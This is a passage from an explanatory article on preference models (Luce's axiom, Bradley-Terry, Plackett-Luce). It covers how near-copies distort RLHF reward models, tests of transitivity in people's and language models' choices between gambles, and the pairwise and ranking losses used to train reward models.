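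In the running example, adding a near-copy of B makes the strengths 4, 2, 2 and 1. Under Luce's rule, A's probability of coming first falls from 4/7 to 4/9, equal to the combined probability of B and its copy. If whatever moves B up or down the ranking moves its copy equally, A's probability stays at 4/7.

### Predicting the best of several answers

If the axiom holds, a reward model fitted to pairs can predict which of K answers people will judge best. The probability that they pick A is exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K answers, where r is the model's reward for an answer. Without the axiom, this formula can be wrong even if the model predicts every pair perfectly.

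In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human choices and then train a language model to produce answers with high reward. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. When people choose from two answers of the popular kind and one of the other kind, the majority splits evenly between the two popular answers, so each gets 30% of the choices while the unpopular answer gets 40%.

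In pairs, each popular answer beats the unpopular one 60% of the time, and the popular answers tie. Strengths of 3, 3 and 2 fit these results exactly. When all three answers are offered, these strengths predict shares of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, but people choose the unpopular answer most often.

### Training on choices from larger sets

Developers make the reverse mistake when they fit Luce's rule to choices among all three answers. The strengths become 3, 3 and 4, so the unpopular answer gets the highest reward. A language model trained to maximize that reward will produce answers that only 40% of people like.

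Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this happens whenever annotators choose from three or more answers and the popular kind's share of the answers exceeds the share of people who like it. Only sets that contain both kinds count towards the first share. With pairs, that share is always one half, because each such set has one answer of each kind, so the reward favours whichever kind the majority likes. Suppose instead that 60% of people like the popular kind, and annotators choose from four answers written by a language model that produces that kind 80% of the time. In sets that contain both kinds, about 66% of the answers are then of the popular kind, which exceeds 60%, so training favours the other kind. The more often a language model already produces the popular kind, the more likely this is to happen.

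The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model.

To test this on real text, Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. A reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs after training on pairs, but in fewer than 50% after training on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

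This happens because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the concise one gets 30%. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into pairwise comparisons might be more robust, but it would not help here. Each choice of the concise answer would count as three wins over informative answers, while each choice of an informative answer would count as only one win over the concise one. Out of 100 choices, the concise answer would win 90 of these comparisons and lose 70.

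The experiment shows that the problem can occur with a real reward model, but not how common it is, because the annotators were simulated and each set had three answers of one kind and one of the other. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then maximizes the reward.

Some other methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it treats an answer's probability as its strength. Suppose there are ten short answers and a hundred long ones, and 60% of people prefer any short answer to any long one. Each short answer must then be 1.5 times as probable as each long one, so the short answers have a total probability of 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, instead of 60%. Since there are usually more ways to word a long answer, Xu and colleagues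 expect this method to favour long answers.

### Near-copies in pairwise training data

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-copies can also distort the usual method when annotators disagree in ways that one set of strengths cannot fit. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by average win rate. Adding a copy of one answer gives the results against that answer more weight in every other answer's average.

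Suppose 60% of annotators prefer B to A, 80% prefer A to C and 65% prefer B to C. B's win rates against the other two answers add up to 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25, and A's add up to 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20, so B gets the higher reward. If we add a near-copy of C, B's total rises to 1.90 and A's to 2.00, so A now gets the higher reward, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a group's choice between A and B should not depend on whether C is also a candidate. A fitted Bradley-Terry model always satisfies Luce's condition because its strengths are fixed, but it can violate the voting condition because those strengths depend on which answers were in the data. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF with two answers produced a language model that almost always gave the one the majority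 preferred. With a third answer in the data, the trained model almost always gave the other of the original two.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are more similar to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies divide one weight between them. In a test, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions of art had the highest. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. Calculating the weights requires a measure of similarity and a decision about which answers count as possible. Procaccia and colleagues leave open how often near-copies cause trouble in real data.

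### Chains of near-certain preferences

Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain, which makes some predictions very sensitive to small changes in a pairwise probability. Suppose p(A,B) = 0.99 and p(B,C) = 0.01. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so their product is 1 and the model predicts p(A,C) = 0.50. If p(A,B) rises to 0.999, its odds become 999 to 1 and the predicted p(A,C) rises to about 0.91.

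*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that, at some probabilities, p(A,C) changes arbitrarily many times as fast as p(A,B). In the example it changes about 25 times as fast at first. The theorem covers every model in which the pairwise probability is a smooth, symmetric, increasing function of the difference between two scores, including Thurstone's normal model. Such a function flattens out near 0 and 1, so a tiny difference between two near-certain probabilities corresponds to a large difference in score. The effect therefore comes from using a single scale of scores and isn't specific to Luce's axiom.

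The effect is large only when both known preferences are close to certain and point in opposite directions. According to Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, p(A,C) changes more than twice as fast as p(A,B) for about 7% of possible combinations of p(A,B) and p(B,C), and more than ten times as fast for about 0.3%. Real data could contain a larger share of these combinations, for example if nearly all annotators reject the same harmful answer.

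In that case, the comparisons with B mostly show that B is much worse than both A and C, and reveal hardly anything about whether A is better than C. If we require only ranking-consistency, p(A,B) = 0.99 and p(B,C) = 0.01 allow any value of p(A,C) from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model still predicts an exact figure, which depends on tiny differences in how often people choose B over A or over C. Comparing A and C directly would be much more informative.

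Xu and Kankanhalli tested the effect by training the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each data set, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the second beat the third in a proportion that ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The data never compared the first animal with the third. The formula predicts that the first animal's probability of beating the third jumps from 0 to 0.84 when that proportion rises from 0 to 0.05. The trained models showed sudden shifts from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but some occurred where the theory did not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the language model's existing biases and difficulties in training caused this mismatch.

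They also prove that the probability of a ranking of three or more items in the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive, meaning that fewer combinations of probabilities make it change rapidly. They conclude that longer rankings may make training more robust, although they cost more to collect. However, the theorem is about how the probability of one full ranking depends on that of another. The pairwise marginals of a Plackett-Luce model still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so p(A,C) is as sensitive to p(A,B) as it is in the Bradley-Terry model. Longer rankings help mainly because they can include direct comparisons of A and C.

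### Models that relax the axiom

As Fang and colleagues note, researchers often keep the axiom despite these criticisms because it makes the mathematics tractable. It needs few parameters, pairwise data are enough to estimate them, and the probability of any choice has a simple formula. The alternatives cost more in various ways:

| Model | Free numbers for ten answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
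| Luce's rule | 9 | Treats near-copies as unrelated |
| Nested choice | 9, plus one per group of similar answers | Someone has to choose the groups |
| Mixture of two populations | 19 | Difficult to analyse and fit |
| Correlated normal values | 53 | Needs choices from three or more answers |
| Context-dependent choice | About 90, if each answer can affect every other | Needs choices from many different sets |

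Nested choice is the smallest change. It puts similar answers in a group, or nest, and lets their values share a random part. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) describes it as a middle ground, because it keeps simple formulas for the choice probabilities and needs far fewer parameters than a model with unrestricted correlations. If B and B′ share a nest and all pairs are even, the probability of choosing A from all three is

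1 / (1 + 2^λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how independent the copies are. At λ = 1 this is Luce's 1/3, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches 1/2. Every pair remains even whatever λ is, so we need choices from all three answers to estimate it here.

A mixture lets strengths vary between people. Suppose half the population gives A a strength of 100 and each copy a strength of 1, while the other half gives A a strength of 1 and each copy 100. Each person obeys the axiom, and the population splits evenly on every pair, but it chooses A from the set of A and its two copies with probability 0.49. *MixDPO* (2026) applies this kind of model to preference optimization; economists call it mixed logit. Fang and colleagues warn that mixtures are notoriously difficult to analyse.

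Another approach draws all the values from a normal distribution in which they may be correlated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more items, infinitely many of these distributions fit any set of pairwise probabilities that the model can produce. They also prove that choices of the best item from every set of three determine the averages and correlations, once we fix the scale and the zero point, which never affect choices. The number of choices their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and they prove that no method can improve much on this growth rate.

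But their guarantee is weak for near-copies. The number of choices it requires also grows as 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the least likely order of any three items. If people almost never rank A between B and B′, then γ is close to zero and the required number is enormous. This number is only an upper bound, so the method may need far fewer choices in practice.

On real data, the correlated model was only slightly more accurate than Luce's. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted a person's preference between two items from that person's ranking of four others. When they simulated people whose values were strongly correlated and whose average values were all equal, Luce's model was right 50% of the time, and the correlated model, fitted to choices from three items, was right 79% of the time. For sushi rankings in which everyone ranked every item, the median accuracy was 66% for Luce's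 model and 68% for the correlated model. For jokes and films, the two models were almost equally accurate.

Correlations matter more when we want to offer several options. A two-item sushi menu chosen with Luce's model had two kinds of tuna, while the one chosen with the correlated model had one kind of tuna and sea urchin. Many people dislike sea urchin, but those who like it tend to care less for tuna, so more people found their favourite on the second menu. Similarly, if we want to show users two answers that suit different tastes, choosing the two with the highest rewards could produce near-copies.

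Nested choice, mixtures and correlated values are all random utility models, which cannot explain every failure of the axiom. In a random utility model, adding an option D that everybody ranks below A cannot change the choice between A and B, because D is never the favourite when A is available. Yet *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an option clearly worse than another often changes language models' odds between the original options. Of the six conditions of rational choice that the study tested, the models satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives least well. Explaining such shifts requires a context-dependent model, in which an answer's score depends on what else is available. Ragain and Ugander used two such models for rankings.

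## Do the choices of people and language models meet these conditions?

A table of pairwise probabilities can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, violate weak stochastic transitivity, or fail to be ranking-consistent. Either of the last two failures also rules out the Bradley-Terry model. The main experiments have tested weak transitivity or ranking consistency, mostly with choices between gambles, so their results are evidence about the Bradley-Terry model only when one of these two conditions fails.

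### How a test works

The researcher asks a person to choose between the items in each pair many times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. The frequency of each choice is an estimate of its probability. Because frequencies vary by chance, they can violate a condition that the underlying probabilities meet.

Suppose someone makes 20 choices on each of three pairs, and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 15 times each. These frequencies of 0.75 violate weak transitivity, and since they add up to 2.25, they also violate the triangle inequalities. But the evidence against the two conditions is not equally strong:

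- If weak transitivity holds, at least one of the three probabilities is no more than one half. Such a probability has at most a 2% chance of producing 15 or more choices out of 20, so we would normally reject weak transitivity.
- If the table is ranking-consistent, all three probabilities can be as high as 2/3. There is then an 11% chance that at least 45 of the 60 choices follow the cycle, so we would not reject ranking consistency.

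With 16 choices out of 20 on each pair, the 11% falls to 2%, and we would reject both.

With more items, many inequalities apply at once. A computer finds the ranking-consistent table that makes the observed choices most likely, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a misfit at least as large. The correct test combines several chi-squared distributions, with weights that the computer estimates by simulation. The ordinary chi-squared test is wrong here because the best-fitting table may lie on a face, an edge or a corner of the solid of ranking-consistent tables, and each case has a different distribution.

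Many experiments use five items. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* (Hess, Daly and Batley, 2018) notes that the triangle inequalities are a complete test of ranking consistency for up to five items. The test is demanding, since only about 5% of all possible five-item tables pass. About 12% meet weak transitivity, because 120 of the 1,024 ways for ten probabilities to fall above or below one half match a ranking.

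Another method uses Bayes factors. We start with a wide spread of possible tables, note what share of them meet the condition, and reweight them by how well they predict the data. The Bayes factor is the new share divided by the old one. McCausland and Marley (2013), in *Prior distributions for random choice structures*, point out that this limits how much support one person's data can give. If all five-item tables are equally likely at first, the share that meets weak transitivity can rise from 120/1,024 to at most 1, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 8.53 however many choices we collect. Evidence against a condition has no such limit, so it can be much stronger than evidence for it.

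### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce intransitive choices. One of his sets had five gambles, which ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance between distant gambles, where the difference in probability is obvious. Someone who does this prefers each gamble to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

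Each participant chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs. Tversky tested weak transitivity and concluded that some participants violated it. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of the task in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. The early replications supported his conclusion, but later research cast doubt on how strong the evidence was.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that weak transitivity is the wrong condition to test if people's preferences change from one moment to the next. In their example, a professor always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she has three rankings of the meeting places by distance. Over a term, her choices form the cycle of 2/3 preferences, which violates weak transitivity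 even though each choice follows that day's ranking.

They therefore tested ranking consistency using Tversky's data, more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and a new experiment with five gambles. Violations of the triangle inequalities were about as frequent as expected by chance (5%). They conclude that preferences are generally transitive, even for gambles designed to produce intransitive ones.

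They also criticize the common practice of counting cycles. Suppose a person prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. There is one cycle if the person prefers 0 to 2, but there are 100 if the exception is 0 over 101. Yet in both cases, reversing that one preference would restore a perfect ranking.

McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, also report a later analysis of weak transitivity in the new experiment, whose 18 participants had each made 20 choices per pair. Only two participants showed evidence worth mentioning against weak transitivity, with Bayes factors of about 6 to 1 and 24 to 1. So most participants seem to have met both conditions, and Tversky's gambles are weaker evidence of intransitivity than they first appeared.

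### Are repeated choices independent?

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but objects to judging it from frequencies alone. Suppose a person judges all three pairs once in each of 100 blocks of questions. In 66 blocks the answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and in the other 34 the opposite cycle. The frequencies around the first cycle are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, so the triangle inequalities hold, even though no block's answers fit a ranking. Somebody like the professor, who switches between three rankings, would produce almost the same frequencies. We can tell these two people apart only by checking which answers occur together in a block.

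The usual statistical test also assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones and that the probabilities stay constant throughout the experiment. Birnbaum doubts both assumptions. In his alternative, the true-and-error model, a person's preferences, transitive or not, stay fixed within a block of questions, but the person makes independent errors in reporting them. Asking about each pair twice in a block gives an estimate of the error rate. If a person makes an error with probability e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement in 18% of blocks implies an error rate of 10%.

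He illustrates the difference with invented data from 200 blocks. A is chosen over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 59.5%. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequalities and weak transitivity, but in 71 blocks the answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the person's true preferences form this cycle in 66% of blocks and the ranking ACB in the rest, but it fits badly if true preferences can only be rankings.

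Regenwetter and four colleagues replied in 2013 that the triangle inequalities don't require independence or constant probabilities, although the statistical test does. They also reported that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates, and that his findings from a third of their data did not recur in the other two thirds. According to Birnbaum's rejoinder, they conceded that methods based on frequencies misdiagnose some of his invented examples. Similarly, in simulations in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, tests of weak transitivity and the triangle inequalities could not show whether a transitive or an intransitive process had produced the choices.

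If a person always chooses according to some ranking, the average probabilities are ranking-consistent even if that person's preferences drift during the experiment. A large enough violation of the triangle inequalities is therefore evidence that the person doesn't always choose this way, unless dependence between answers makes the violation look more significant than it is. For example, someone who remembers an answer and repeats it provides less information than two independent answers would. Passing the test is weaker evidence for rankings, because it shows only that a ranking distribution could have produced the frequencies.

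McCausland and colleagues looked for people who chose one item of a pair for a while and then switched to the other. Of their 141 participants, 12 did this often enough to fail the test at the 5% level, compared with about seven expected by chance. One person switched exactly once on each of the ten pairs. These results suggest that strong drift was uncommon in their experiment, but with only six choices per pair, the test could easily miss weaker forms of dependence.

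Some researchers still think that certain gambles reveal real intransitivity. Suppose three gambles each have three equally likely payouts: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. The probability is 5/9 that A pays more than B, that B pays more than C, and that C pays more than A. A person who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and so fail all three conditions. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* argues that sets of gambles with this property cast doubt on current transitive theories of risky choice. The argument depends on how many people choose by this rule.

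### Variable preferences and inconsistent ones

Several earlier studies had found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region involved in valuing things, make more cyclical choices than healthy people. This could mean that their preferences do not form a ranking, or that their rankings change more often. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested whether people's choices were consistent with rankings that can change. It compared 13 people with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Each person chose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles.

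| Group | Tests | Significant violations of ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 39 | 0 |
| Other frontal damage | 30 | 1 |
| Healthy | 60 | 5 |

That makes six violations in 129 tests, about what a 5% threshold would produce by chance. (The paper's text gives 124 passes, but its breakdown gives 123.) However, five of the six violations involved gambles, and four of those five came from the 20 healthy people, when chance would produce about one. Some healthy people may therefore have chosen between gambles in a way that no distribution over rankings explains.

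The people with ventromedial damage did make more cyclical choices than the healthy group (9.9% compared with 5.7%) on a separate set of items, where they judged each pair only once. Their decisions also had more random variation, according to a model of their choices and response times. Together with the ranking tests, this suggests that their preferences are less stable than other people's but still form rankings.

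One patient's choices between gambles met one of the three conditions and violated the other two. The patient chose B over A in 10 of 15 trials, A over C in 10 and C over B in 8. These majorities form a cycle, which violates weak transitivity, and the odds around the cycle multiply to about 4.6 instead of the 1 that Bradley-Terry requires. The triangle inequalities hold because the frequencies add up to 1.87. Neither violation is convincing evidence that the underlying probabilities also break the conditions. If the patient had chosen C over B in 7 trials instead of 8, there would have been no cycle, and chance could easily produce a product this far from 1.

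A different picture comes from a brain-imaging experiment in which 30 people chose 20 times on each pair of five gambles. The original researchers used an index of their own and classified 18 participants as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the choices and tested ranking consistency and weak transitivity separately. They treated a Bayes factor above about 3.16 as strong evidence. Counting factors below 1/3.16 as strong evidence against a condition gives:

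| | Strong evidence against weak transitivity | No strong evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence against ranking consistency** | 8 people | 1 person |
| **No strong evidence against it** | 2 people | 19 people |

For the person in the top right, the evidence favoured weak transitivity by a factor of 3.46 and counted against ranking consistency by a factor of 100. For one of the two people in the bottom left, it favoured ranking consistency by a factor of 3.32 and counted against weak transitivity. The two conditions can therefore give different results for real people as well as in constructed examples. The choices of all eleven people outside the bottom right are also hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model.

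Nine people out of 30 is a higher rate than in the other experiments, even though the task was similar. When Brown and colleagues chose the best model for each person, they classified seven people under models that allow intransitive preferences, six under a distribution over rankings and eight under weak transitivity. The evidence was too weak to choose a model for the remaining nine. Transitive preferences therefore seem common in this experiment but far from universal.

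### Choices from larger sets

Data on pairs are not enough to test everything that a ranking distribution implies. McCausland and colleagues therefore took five gambles and asked 141 people to choose six times from each of the 26 subsets of two or more, which let them test all the Block-Marschak conditions. They also tested the triangle inequalities, but not weak transitivity, because six choices per pair were too few. The gambles were Tversky's, with the prizes updated to 2014 dollars, and participants played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

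The data favoured a ranking distribution for 115 people and counted against it for 26. The evidence was slight for most individuals, but for four people it was more than 50 to 1 against a ranking distribution. Combining all the participants, the researchers estimated that 80% to 96% of people choose in line with a ranking distribution.

The larger sets made the test more informative. Under the researchers' starting assumptions, one person's data could favour the triangle inequalities by a factor of at most 2.1, but could favour the Block-Marschak conditions by up to 16.7, because those are much harder to meet by chance. The largest factors among the participants were about 3.5.

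The evidence of failure is better in a special case that marketing researchers call the asymmetric dominance effect. People choose between two options, and then the researcher adds a third that is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second. Many experiments have found that people then choose the first option more often. This violates regularity, so no ranking distribution can explain it. The choices from pairs may still be ranking-consistent, so a test that uses only pairs could miss the effect.

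### Language models choosing between gambles

Song and colleagues gave the same kind of gambles to 20 open-weight language models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Google, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model saw five sets of five gambles, three of them Tversky's, in six formats. This gave 30 tables of pairwise probabilities per model, or 600 in total. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so Song and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A table failed if any of its ten trios violated the condition.

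At a temperature of 1, the standard setting for how random a model's output is, about 26% of tables violated weak transitivity and about 11% were not ranking-consistent. Of the 6,000 trios, 330 (5.5%) formed a majority cycle. Of these cycles, 222 ran in the direction Tversky had predicted for people, with the larger prize preferred when two gambles were closer together and the better chance of winning preferred when they were further apart.

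The two conditions gave different pictures of instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests:

| Average passes out of 30 | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| Ranking consistency | 28.5 | 24.9 |

A likely explanation is that the base models' average probabilities are closer to one half. If a model nearly always chooses whichever gamble comes first, averaging over the two orders gives a probability near one half for every pair. Such probabilities are well inside the ranking-consistent region, so the model passes that test even if it has no preferences among the gambles. Weak transitivity is more sensitive to small changes near one half, because a shift from 0.501 to 0.499 can create a cycle.

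Raising the temperature also makes ranking consistency easier to satisfy. At temperature T, the odds between two answers are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.8 each at temperature 1. The probabilities add up to 2.4, so no ranking distribution fits. At temperature 2, the odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1 and each probability becomes 2/3, which is the strongest cycle a ranking distribution allows. The preferences still form a cycle, so they violate weak transitivity and don't fit Bradley-Terry.

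Song and colleagues found this pattern in the averages. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2, the average number of ranking-consistent tables rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, while the results for weak transitivity hardly changed. They attribute the rise to probabilities moving closer to one half rather than to more coherent preferences. Google's Gemma 3 27B was an exception, with only five or six ranking-consistent tables at any temperature.

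In another test, 12 models became less consistent on average when they could see their ten most recent choices. The average number of ranking-consistent tables fell from 26.4 to 16.7, and the number that met weak transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1. The results also depended heavily on the order of the questions. For one model, Llama 2 13B, the number of ranking-consistent tables ranged from 0 to 30 across ten random orders.

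Song and colleagues say that the models violated transitivity far more often than people do with these gambles. The comparison is not quite fair, because they read the models' probabilities directly and counted any violation, however small, while the tests on people count a violation only when chance is an unlikely explanation. The results also may not apply to the strongest models. The models tested were fairly small by current standards, and the researchers left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because their developers can change them without notice and do not provide reliable output probabilities.

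### Cycles in judgments of answers

Language models' verdicts on other models' answers are not always transitive either. Song and colleagues cite *Investigating non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-judge*, a 2025 paper by Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk, as evidence. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, regardless of the order of the answers, every probability is 0 or 1, and a single cycle of preferences violates all three conditions.

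Cycles are much weaker evidence if the verdicts are random or if a different annotator judges each pair. In the running example, three independent judgments of the answers with strengths 4, 2 and 1 form a cycle about 18% of the time (8/45), even though the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. The table shows the highest rate of cycles that each condition allows when every pair in a trio gets one independent judgment.

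| Condition | Highest possible share of cyclical trios | Case that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1/4 | All three items equally strong |
| Ranking consistency | 1/3 | The cycle of 2/3 preferences |
| Weak transitivity | 1/2 | A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C split evenly |

Suppose 20% of the trios in a set of human comparisons form cycles. If the judgments are independent, this rate doesn't contradict any of the three conditions. But if each annotator had judged all three pairs in a trio, the same rate would show that many annotators were not answering from one fixed ranking. They might have made mistakes, changed their minds between questions, or had preferences that do not form a ranking. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask the same annotators about the same pairs again.

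## How are reward models trained from pairs and from rankings?

Developers who train a reward model usually assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, though real choices may not fit it exactly. For each comparison, a formula called the loss measures how badly the current rewards predicted the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average loss.

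### The pairwise loss

For a single comparison, the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Since σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, the loss is small for an expected choice and large for a surprising one. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer wins. With the rewards from the running example (about 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C), the loss is 0.41 when an annotator prefers A to B and 1.10 when an annotator prefers B to A.

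The gradient of the loss pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down by the same amount, which is the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. In the example, each preference for A over B widens the gap between their rewards with a push of 1/3, and each preference for B narrows it with a push of 2/3. If two thirds of the annotators prefer A, the pushes balance, because 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 × 2/3, and the rewards stop moving. If three quarters preferred A, the gap would grow until the model's odds for A were 3 to 1.

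### What the comparisons leave open

The loss contains only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change it. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. If a reward model assigns a reward of 3 to an answer about cooking and 2 to an answer about tax law, we cannot conclude from the comparisons that the first answer is better.

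Comparisons can also fail to give a finite difference between scores, as with the NASCAR drivers who finished last in every race. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that finite estimates exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. If annotators judge each pair of answers only once, fitting a separate score to each answer would make the gap between the two scores grow without limit. A reward model is less prone to this because one function has to fit the comparisons for all the prompts. Developers can also add a penalty for large rewards.

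### Two losses for a ranking

Annotators sometimes rank several answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. OpenAI used such rankings in 2022 for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) reports that OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applied the pairwise loss to each, a method called rank breaking. The alternative is to use the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking.

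Suppose an annotator ranks three answers ABC. If a, b and c are their rewards, the two losses are

- pairwise: −log σ(a − b) − log σ(a − c) − log σ(b − c)
- Plackett-Luce: −log [exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c))] − log [exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c))]

The last term is the same in both losses, because −log σ(b − c) is the negative log probability of choosing B over C. The losses differ because the pairwise loss counts A's win as two separate wins, over B and over C, while the Plackett-Luce loss counts it as one choice from three. With strengths 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the pairwise loss is −log(16/45) = 1.03 and the Plackett-Luce loss is −log(8/21) = 0.97.

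They also push the rewards differently. Starting from these strengths, the ranking ABC produces the following pushes:

| Answer | Pairwise loss | Plackett-Luce loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.533 | +0.429 |
| B | 0 | +0.048 |
| C | −0.533 | −0.476 |

Each pairwise push equals the answer's expected rank under the model minus the rank the annotator gave it. This follows from a result in Han and Xu (2023), *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*. The expected ranks are 1.533 for A, 2 for B and 2.467 for C. The annotator ranked B second, which matches its expected rank, so its reward does not change. Training stops when every answer's average rank matches its expected rank under the model.

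The Plackett-Luce loss instead goes through the ranking from the top and adds up each answer's chance of being chosen at every stage where it was available. B had a chance of 2/7 in the first stage and 2/3 in the second, a total of 20/21. B was chosen once, so its reward rises by 1 − 20/21 = 1/21.

A ranking of any length, like a single comparison, determines the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant. If we add 10 to a, b and c, every exponential in the Plackett-Luce formula is multiplied by exp(10), which cancels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that listwise models learn an absolute scale while pairwise models learn only differences in reward.

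### Why the pairwise loss finds the right rewards

The summed pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the all-pairs product. This product is not a ranking probability, because its values over the six orders sum to 37/45 rather than 1. Minimizing the loss still gives the right rewards.

Splitting rankings into pairs works because the loss is a sum with one term for each pair. Averaged over many rankings, the term for A and B depends only on how often A ranks above B, and it is smallest when the rewards a and b make σ(a − b) equal that frequency. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the frequencies are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. The rewards log 4, log 2 and log 1 match all three, so they minimize every term. One annotator's three comparisons depend on one another, but this doesn't change the result, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even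 when the terms are dependent.

Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood. Each factor is a correct probability on its own, but multiplying them ignores the dependence between the events. Han and Xu prove that if the comparisons connect all the items, the Bradley-Terry product closest to the true Plackett-Luce distribution has the same rewards as that distribution.

Dividing the product by its sum over all rankings would make it a proper probability distribution, but would distort the estimated strengths. The result would be the Babington Smith model with Bradley-Terry strengths, which describe comparisons before any cycles are discarded. Fitting this model to the same rankings gives strengths of about 2.9, 1.7 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1.

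### How much is a ranking worth?

The dependence between pairs does affect how precise the estimates are. Four answers make six pairs, which could have 64 combinations of results if the comparisons were independent, but only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking. Nine answers make 36 pairs and about 69 billion combinations, of which 362,880 are consistent with a ranking. A researcher who treats the pairs as independent will overestimate the amount of evidence and report error bars that are too small.

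When all K answers are equally good, the true variance of the estimates is (K + 1)/3 times the variance we get by treating the pairs as independent. For nine answers, the true standard error is about 1.8 times the reported one.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Equivalent independent comparisons | Extra rankings the pairwise loss needs to match Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 6% |
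| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 14% |

A researcher can get correct error bars by treating each ranking, rather than each pair, as one observation and measuring how much the gradient varies between rankings. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives the formula for large samples.

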